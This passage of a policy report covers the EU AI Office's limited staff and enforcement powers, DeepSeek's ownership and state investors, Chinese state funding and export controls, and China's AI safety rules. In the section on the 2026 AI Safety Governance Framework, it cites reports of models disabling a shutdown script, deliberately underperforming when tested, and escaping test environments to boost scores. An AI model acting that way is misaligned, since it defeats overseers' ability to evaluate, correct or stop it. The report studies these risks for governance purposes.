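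The AI Office has few staff to supervise frontier models. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has since put its total at more than 125. Even if all 40 supervised frontier models, there would be only about four for each of the ten or so leading developers, and some of them also handle guidelines, research and relations with other governments. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

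The office gets help from the Scientific Panel and from Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, who now advises it on testing. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for learning about accidents inside laboratories. But part-time advisers cannot replace engineers who examine models every day, and many of those engineers can earn far more at the companies they would supervise.

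Until August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand access and fine a provider that refuses. Draft procedural rules would let its inspectors examine model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports. These powers are for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so they do not give ENISA or European banks a right to use a model for their own defence.

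A lack of political will, as well as a lack of staff, may limit enforcement. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. If the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead, they would be some evidence against that concern.

### DeepSeek and the limits of European reach

With Chinese open-weight models, the Commission faces a different problem, which is what to do if a developer ignores its duties. The law is fairly clear. Publishing weights free of charge can count as placing a model on the market, and the exemptions for open-source developers do not cover models with systemic risk, so a Chinese developer above the threshold would have the same duties as Anthropic.

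European data authorities have already faced that difficulty. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored it in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after sending its questions, the Garante rejected this reply and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

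In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to bring its transfers of German users' data to China into line with EU law or to withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither. In June she reported the app as illegal content to Apple and Google, American companies with large businesses in Europe, because she had more leverage over them than over DeepSeek. The two companies were left to decide whether to block the app.

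None of this affected the weights. Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its own cloud service the day before the Italian order, and anyone could download the model and run it without sending data to China. This was acceptable, even welcome, to the data authorities, because they were concerned with where personal information went. It would be a serious problem for the AI Office, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous on a server in Italy as on one in China, and possibly more so, since whoever runs it can remove the safeguards.

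An order to withdraw such a model could stop the developer's own sales in Europe, but it could not recall the copies. The rules for models also don't bind every company that hosts or adapts one. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant, which roughly means that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A European company adapting DeepSeek's V3 would need about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to reach that level. Few adaptations come close, so many people in Europe could be using a dangerous model while the Commission has no provider it can enforce the rules against.

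DeepSeek has cooperated with European authorities at least once. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent false information, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments. Better warnings are easy to provide, but the duties for systemic risk would require DeepSeek to show a foreign government how it tests and secures its best models.

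Alibaba is more exposed because it has cloud customers in Europe and owns the shopping platform AliExpress, which made binding commitments to the Commission under the Digital Services Act in 2025. The Commission could therefore put real pressure on Alibaba over its Qwen models. It would be much less likely to collect a fine from a developer whose offices, servers and paying customers are nearly all in China.

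## How far the Chinese state directs frontier AI development

The Chinese state puts a great deal of money into AI and increasingly decides where the results may go. There is much less evidence that officials tell the leading companies what to build. The sources for these claims vary in quality, roughly in this order from strongest to weakest:

1. *Official documents*, such as the State Council's plans or the order that made Meta give up Manus. They show what the state wants, pays for or forbids, though not always what happened next.
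2. *Company filings*, such as DeepSeek's entries in the business registry. They show who owns a company and who manages the partnerships that hold its shares, but private side agreements do not appear in them.
3. *Reporting from named people or published records*, such as counts of military tenders.
4. *Reporting from unnamed people*. Most of what outsiders know about talks between ministries and laboratories comes from such reports, and later documents have confirmed some of them.
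5. *Inference*, for example from a company's address in a subsidised district.

### The national plans

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, issued in July 2017, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan was a "catalyzing force" for ministries, research institutes, local governments and companies, according to research from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. But Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not foresee generative models. That November, the science ministry assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek, but it did not assign any of them a general-purpose language model.

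*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China. The state's 2017 plan had picked the right field but the wrong products, which suggests some limits to what a plan can do.

AI Plus, the plan of August 2025, mostly sets targets for the people and companies that use AI. The State Council has also called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), written with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees treat the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy. The dates only partly support this, because DeepSeek published R1's weights seven months before AI Plus, and Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights since 2023. The state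 more likely adopted a practice that companies had begun for their own reasons, then backed it with money and prestige.

The closest thing to an order to build general intelligence is a phrase in China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 about exploring "pathways" towards it. The phrase sets no deadline or budget, and a company could satisfy it by doing what it already planned to do. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that China has organised around open development and rapid deployment. On this account, China expects to lead through widespread use and repeated improvement, without needing a single breakthrough model. The paper leaves open whether China prefers this route or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

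### How state money reaches AI companies

The Chinese state influences frontier AI development mainly through government guidance funds. A ministry or local government puts public money into a fund whose rules favour certain industries, and the fund invests it alongside private money. Managers of national funds rarely choose the companies themselves, as Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. They usually delegate that choice to regional funds or private venture firms that know the industry.

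Suppose a national fund commits 1 billion yuan to a fund in Zhejiang province. The province adds another billion, and a private manager raises 2 billion more and buys a tenth of Blue Heron, the invented developer in Hangzhou. Public money paid for half of that stake, but the private manager chose Blue Heron to earn a return. Officials in Beijing only wrote the list of favoured industries.

Start-ups also have fewer alternatives to state money than they once did. Wang reports that foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, as tensions with Washington grew. Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 hurt private Chinese funds too. By 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82% of new money going into venture funds. A developer that accepts state money today may want closer ties to the government, or it may have found no other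 investors.

The totals in circulation measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) | Capital committed to guidance funds, in all industries | About two decades |
| More than $184 billion | Economists' estimate of what state-guided funds invested in AI companies | 2000–2023 |
| 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund | Set up in January 2025 |
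| 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Size of a national venture fund for AI, chips, quantum technology and other sectors | Launched less than a year later |
| More than 90% | State-affiliated share of the capital commitments that the data firm Zerone tracks in China's private-equity market | 2025 |

The Zerone figure, just under 79% in 2021, comes from Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. The $184 billion comes from New York Times reporting, which the Greek news site enikos.gr summarises. According to the same account, private investment in American AI was $285 billion in 2025 alone. Committed capital is money that a fund has promised but may not spend in full, and "AI companies" includes many firms that have never trained a large model.

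The National AI Industry Investment Fund's mandate matters more than its size. China's industry and finance ministries set up the fund days after the United States tightened chip export controls. It invests in young companies along the whole supply chain, including computing, data, robots and self-driving vehicles. Its capital is less than a sixth of the 380 billion yuan that Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

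Local governments also pay for computing. At a technology park outside Beijing, which Xi visited in February, the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, enikos.gr reports. Shanghai gives companies vouchers that cover part of their bill for renting chips. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American business intelligence firm Strider, counts more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. If all the projects it identified went ahead, their capacity would exceed 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), compared with an official target of 105 for 2025. However, Chinese media reported in early 2025 that as much as 80% of the newly built capacity stood unused.

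Finally, the state has made it easier for AI developers to sell shares. In June 2025 the securities regulator opened a route for AI companies that are not yet profitable to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. Z.ai plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic listing on pursuing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Private savers provide most of the money raised this way, but a regulator decides which companies may raise it.

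The House Homeland Security Committee reports that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep leading Chinese developers going through heavy losses. This is plausible, and the filings on DeepSeek support part of it. The committee's chairmen also make the stronger claim that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Much of their investigation concerned American users of Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which are unlikely to know who gives orders inside DeepSeek or Z.ai. The chairmen also relied on classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

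### DeepSeek's ownership

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* mentions online speculation about state support and places both companies in a heavily subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou. Their location is weak evidence of state support, since many other companies have offices there. DeepSeek took no outside capital until 2026, when it raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds.

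Liang increased his control of DeepSeek before admitting outside investors. A registry filing of 27 April recorded an increase in his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. A partnership he controls held the other 66%. The article puts his overall control at about 84%, which appears to measure ownership. His share of the votes was probably higher, because he also ran the partnership.

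DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in some 20 billion himself, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The Information, an American technology publication, reported the unusual terms, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes and could not sell for five years. The National AI Industry Investment Fund invested directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no such lock-up. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify the details and that DeepSeek did not comment.

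The article on ciw.news concludes that Beijing got the only outside vote, and that a company doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and the state. This is right about the form of the deal, but the fund's stake is tiny. It invested about 980 million yuan in a company that investors valued at $52 billion to $59 billion, or very roughly 380 billion yuan:

0.98 billion ÷ 380 billion ≈ 0.26%

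If votes are proportional to shares, the fund could never outvote Liang. A contract could still give it a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or a right to inspect documents. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. No public document shows whether the fund has similar rights at DeepSeek, and this is the most important gap in the evidence about the company.

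In July DeepSeek told would-be investors in its second funding round that it was suspending the deal, according to people who spoke to Fan and Li (2026) for *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The sources said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told earlier backers. Liang had promised investors that he would pursue AGI and keep publishing open-source models, and his managers put research ahead of quick profits. These are unusual terms for an investment worth billions.

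DeepSeek sought at least 10 billion yuan and raised 105.5 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The business registry recorded the result in November. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that 31 new investors joined Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, and that they have no votes. A company 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership, though it holds only 0.0001% of the partnership's capital.

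State-linked investors were much more prominent in DeepSeek's second funding round than in its first. Registry data in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) show that China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the partnership. China Telecom and funds linked to the insurer China Life and the investment bank CICC also joined, bringing the combined stake to about 25%. *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場* (聯合新聞網) relays a separate estimate by The Information that state-backed investors supplied 27% of the second round and 2% of the first. The estimate is more credible because its second-round figure is close to the combined stake.

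Since the partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, the state-backed investors' share of the company from this round is:

27% × 17.265% ≈ 4.7%

Including the AI fund's earlier stake, state-linked investors have a claim on about 5% of DeepSeek, nearly all of it without votes. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, had interpreted the June terms as a way to secure Liang's control, and the second round fits that interpretation. According to 杨, DeepSeek vetted its investors and refused nearly all requests for better terms. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. A company under close state direction would be unlikely to treat public investors this way.

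Liang's legal control of DeepSeek is weak evidence of how he would respond to a request from a senior official, because Beijing can put pressure on a company without owning its shares. Officials can delay a company's stock market listing, refuse it an export licence or stop its staff from travelling. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list on the STAR Market, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with regulators.

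### State laboratories

China also has public laboratories that work on advanced AI. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry support, presented Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, which made it one of the largest in the world. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie led that work. Other public laboratories include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The state-owned carrier China Telecom also trains its own models.

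Some of this research pursues general intelligence by unusual methods. According to The Washington Times (2025), William Hannas of Georgetown University, formerly of the CIA, and his colleagues describe a pilot project in Wuhan that develops an AI system in interactive learning environments. They consider it among China's most aggressive efforts to reach AGI. Another public project, launched on 23 December 2025, gives AI agents direct access to the national supercomputing network so they can do scientific research without human oversight. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presents it as a rival to the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for AI in science.

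The Chinese state runs AI research and chooses some of its goals, but companies built all the Chinese models that compete near the top in 2026 (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's latest). Public laboratories have probably contributed more to the frontier by training people who then left for those companies than by building models.

### Controls on people, deals and exports

Beijing's interventions are easier to document when they restrict activity. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The Straits Times reported that by July 2026 China had expanded travel curbs to top AI talent at private companies. These accounts come from the press, so it is hard to tell how many people the curbs cover or how often officials grant exceptions. Such curbs keep know-how in the country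 but do not determine what researchers work on.

The Manus case is much better documented. Although Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce examined the deal. A security review under the planning commission then led to an order in April 2026 to reverse it. The Straits Times' sources said the authorities were also investigating other start-ups that had moved abroad. By October, Manus had raised more than $500 million as an independent company and was reopening its Beijing office (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Beijing stopped Meta from owning Manus, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it told the company what to build.

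Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part in the mid-2026 talks about foreign access to Chinese models. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that officials had also brought up restricting who may fund AI start-ups, and had discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The Standard's *China tightens DeepSeek and other AI models* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the government might also review models more strictly before release and delay some of them.

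On 16 October the ministry published a draft that adds 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a large model abroad if the model meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
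- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It has "global leading capability", which means a place in the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and four had passed the second. The third gives officials plenty of discretion, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking and rankings disagree.

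The draft is milder than the July reports suggested. It would not cover technology that is already public, such as model weights that a company has published. Exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but putting a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Most of the AI items also protect commercial secrets, and ChinaTalk points out that Xi treats intellectual property as part of national security.

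The ministry allowed a month for comments but required companies to register exports immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that, by 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. An official document has now confirmed the core of what Reuters' sources said in July, but one unnamed person is still the only source for the proposals on funding and leaks. If the draft becomes law as written, the state will have a formal say in whether developers may distribute their best models abroad, a business strategy that has served them well.

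### Military links

Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, are buying systems built on commercial models. Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. But an army unit or its contractor can download and install these models without asking the developer, so the tenders prove military demand but not that the companies cooperated. In June 2025, an unnamed US official made a far more serious claim to Reuters, that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services.

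Under its official policy of "military-civil fusion", Beijing wants the PLA and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian companies, as CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* describes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, based the study on nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Strider found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centres, about one in ten, have documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. The 88 include both close partners of the military and firms whose only known link is to a sanctioned organisation.

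Z.ai faces the most specific accusation of any major developer. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, and the company said this had no factual basis. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on Z.ai's links with the PLA's Cyberspace Force. A developer with military customers may still choose its own research goals. American laboratories also sell to the Pentagon, and few people conclude that the Pentagon runs them.

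### The claim of a Chinese "Manhattan Project"

Some Americans have described a far more centralised effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That project had one military commander, a secret budget, its own towns and more than 100,000 workers.

Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used the claim to seek government funding. The New Yorker reported that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme and that one official called the claim a "sales pitch". This account is second-hand, taken from a summary of the New Yorker report in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026).

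In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* looked for support for this claim in the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend an American race to build it. The commission's own 2026 paper describes open development and widespread use, which fit poorly with the idea of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

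Specialists disagree about how much Beijing wants AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the leadership now sees AGI as attainable and necessary, and has combined research and adoption into a single "state-directed project". Its evidence includes the release of DeepSeek's R1 and a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is a certainty. These two examples show what companies want, but they do not show that officials set the goal.

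CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* offers better evidence of serious intent. It reviews Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most concerned routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI, and the study concludes that China's stated ambition is genuine. However, the scientists published this work openly, which suggests it was not part of a secret programme.

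A hidden project could still exist, but it would need a great many advanced chips, which China lacks, and some of the country's best researchers, whom companies are competing to hire. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. DeepSeek has also lost Luo Fuli, who contributed to its V3 model, to Xiaomi, and Guo Daya to ByteDance. According to ciw.news, such departures led Liang to raise outside money, because researchers want share options with a clear market value. A government that had centralised the work would be unlikely to let rival companies compete for its scientists.

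### Competition among the developers

Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls China's domestic AI competition brutal. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek all build large models and compete for much the same users and engineers. A planner could have saved a lot of money and scarce computing power by merging several of them. Wang reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years, out of a much larger number, most of which never trained a frontier model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction of Chinese developers to industry constraints as well as Beijing's policy.

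State support may even have increased the number of competing AI companies. Because Beijing delegates decisions to provinces and cities, each can back a local company. The solar panel and electric car industries developed in a similar way, with too many factories, falling prices and eventually a few very strong companies. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which suits a system where many companies compete within limits the state sets.

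Ownership of Chinese AI companies overlaps more than their rivalry suggests. Tencent builds its own models and has also invested about 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces Chinese corporate ownership, studied five AI start-ups and found that each combined money from founders, technology companies and the state in different proportions. It calls "private or state-owned?" the wrong question. That is fair as a description of ownership, but the mix of investors matters less for control, because even a large stake gives an investor little power without voting rights.

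### Where each developer stands

The four grades of state involvement (state-run, state-directed, state-funded and state-aligned) apply to the main developers roughly as follows.

| Developer | Grade with the best support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public laboratories and China Telecom | State-run | Public ownership or funding |
| Z.ai | State-funded, probably state-aligned | Investment by several city governments' funds; military links that the US government alleges and the company disputes |
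| DeepSeek | State-funded in small part, probably state-aligned | State-linked investors own about 5%, nearly all of it without votes |
| ByteDance | State-aligned | A state-backed investor's 1% stake and board seat in its main Chinese subsidiary |
| Alibaba and Tencent | State-aligned | They finance AI from their own businesses, but went through the regulatory crackdown of 2021 |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | State-aligned at most | Founders run them, with private backers that include Alibaba |

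"State-aligned" is the least certain grade in the table, since almost any large Chinese company would obey the law and talk up national goals.

None of the companies is clearly state-directed, although DeepSeek may have come close once. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training while still trying to use Huawei's chips to run the finished model. If the report is accurate, officials influenced an important technical decision, but the company reversed it when it did not work.

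## How China regulates the safety of its own frontier models

The Chinese state controls what its AI companies release more tightly than what they build. Unlike in the EU, a company in China needs official approval before it offers a chatbot to the public. But the compulsory checks mostly concern what the chatbot tells its users, especially about politics. Officials describe the dangers of cyberattack and loss of control in growing detail, but so far they address these dangers mainly through guidance that companies may legally ignore.

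### From training to public release

The central law is the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. It applies when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The law applies regardless of the model's size or ability.

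Suppose Blue Heron, the invented developer in Hangzhou, wants to launch a chatbot. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. *Training.* Blue Heron must obtain its data lawfully, respect copyright and personal information, and write clear rules for the people who label the data. These duties are binding, but nobody in government has to approve the training run.
2. *Content testing.* Blue Heron tests the chatbot itself or hires a laboratory. The pass marks come from a technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. It is guidance in form, but regulators rely on it when they review applications, so companies treat it as compulsory.
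3. *Security assessment and filing.* Blue Heron sends its results to the provincial cyberspace office, where officials try out the chatbot before passing the file to Beijing. This step is binding for any service that could sway public opinion, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot.
4. *Labelling.* Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have needed a label that users can notice and another in the file's metadata. This is binding too.
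5. *Inspection.* After launch, officials can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. If the chatbot produces illegal content, Blue Heron must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The tester then asks at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Finally, the tester asks at least 300 questions that the chatbot should answer, many of them about China's political system, history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

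The Cyberspace Administration can stop a launch by withholding clearance, and it can have a service suspended later. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the agency finished the rules, CNA reports. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. The procedure keeps few companies out permanently, and the agency had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024.

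### Laws, standards and drafts

| In force or published | Instrument | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding |
| February 2024 | *Basic Security Requirements* for those services | Guidance; a voluntary national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Labelling rules | Binding, with a mandatory technical standard |
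| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but its article on AI gives developers no new duties |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Official policy |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| In preparation | National standard for the safety of AI agents | Mandatory once adopted |

A new article in the Cybersecurity Law is the first to mention AI, but it mostly lists what the government will do, such as supporting research, supplying computing power and improving risk monitoring. It is in a chapter on promoting cybersecurity and is mainly a policy signal, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety research group in Beijing and Singapore. Other amendments raised the law's fines.

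The policy on agents deals more closely with the dangers that worry von der Leyen and Amodei. CNA reports that it lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions. Users are to have the final say. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says the mandatory standard now in preparation would be the world's first of its kind. For now, developers have two practice guides, one of which is still a draft.

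China has no general AI law. The State Council planned one in 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its 2025 legislative plan. An official said in September 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times. Legal experts have written unofficial drafts.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a yearly survey of AI risks and remedies since 2024. It prepares the survey under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) notes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses these yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

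Both versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework treat loss of control as a future danger. The 2024 version said it could not be ruled out, and that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in thinking, China Daily reported.

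TC260's 2026 update, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, draws on industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed badly on purpose once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of their test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control the speed or direction of this improvement.

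The framework classifies deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions as "inherent" risks, meaning flaws in the technology itself. Xi used the same word in July, and this classification lends some support to Rebecca Arcesati's suggestion in DigiChina that he may have had such flaws in mind. But the category is broad and also includes foreign export controls that cut China off from chips.

The framework's remedies are less striking than the risks it describes. Zhao notes that TC260 now asks developers to check safety during training. According to an analysis in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, the framework recommends giving each agent a separate identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. But it also calls innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products and make mistakes under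 supervision. It neither gives outside evaluators a right to enter laboratories nor proposes slowing development.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Such guidance can become a requirement in practice. The 2024 content tests also began as a technical document and became a practical condition of launching a chatbot. If the Cyberspace Administration started asking for evidence on deception or sandbox escapes in its filings, developers would have to supply it, even without a change in the law.

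### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The 2024 content tests list material that violates "core socialist values" as the first group of risks, such as calls to overthrow the government or split the country. The other groups are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Under a separate note, companies should also consider longer-term dangers, including self-replication and help with biological weapons, but these have no pass mark, so a chatbot could pass every content test and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

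Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 3,500 AI products and had some 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content removed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories treat safety largely as a matter of compliance, and that the authorities concentrate on content more than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Chinese officials include the Party's political goals in their idea of safety. Regulators in Brussels and Beijing can therefore mean quite different things when they call a model safe.

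Testing for the other dangers has begun, but it is mostly voluntary. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark (AI Safety in China). Companies can register for its 2026 assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China).

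Some officials recognise the shortfall. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said in September that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. A researcher at an affiliated academy described a system that would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports both remarks. Earlier that month Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, had urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems.

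China could extend its existing procedure to these dangers more easily than a country starting from nothing. An office already receives test results and can refuse a launch, so a test of hacking ability would be one more condition for approval. Lawfare expects such rules because it predicts that criminals will use capable open-weight models for hacking and that some of the attacks will embarrass the Party. Tests for loss of control would be harder to add because they would have to check how an agent acts, and the existing tests cover only what a chatbot says.

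### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers disclose much less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found no public safety framework at three of the eight companies it examined, namely the three Chinese ones, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute's next report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), credits five American developers with fuller frameworks, though it describes them as having "weak teeth". A published framework is not necessarily a good one, and in 2025 Meta and xAI received the same overall grade, a D, as DeepSeek and Z.ai.

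Several Chinese companies have not fulfilled all their safety commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai and other developers agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done so, though compliance was also uneven among signatories from other countries. Chinese companies have also made domestic commitments. DeepSeek joined the first round of these but not the second.

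The best Chinese work on these risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public institution that published a safety framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Under the framework, developers should strengthen a model's safeguards and limit its release when it crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment when it crosses a red line. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyberattack, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

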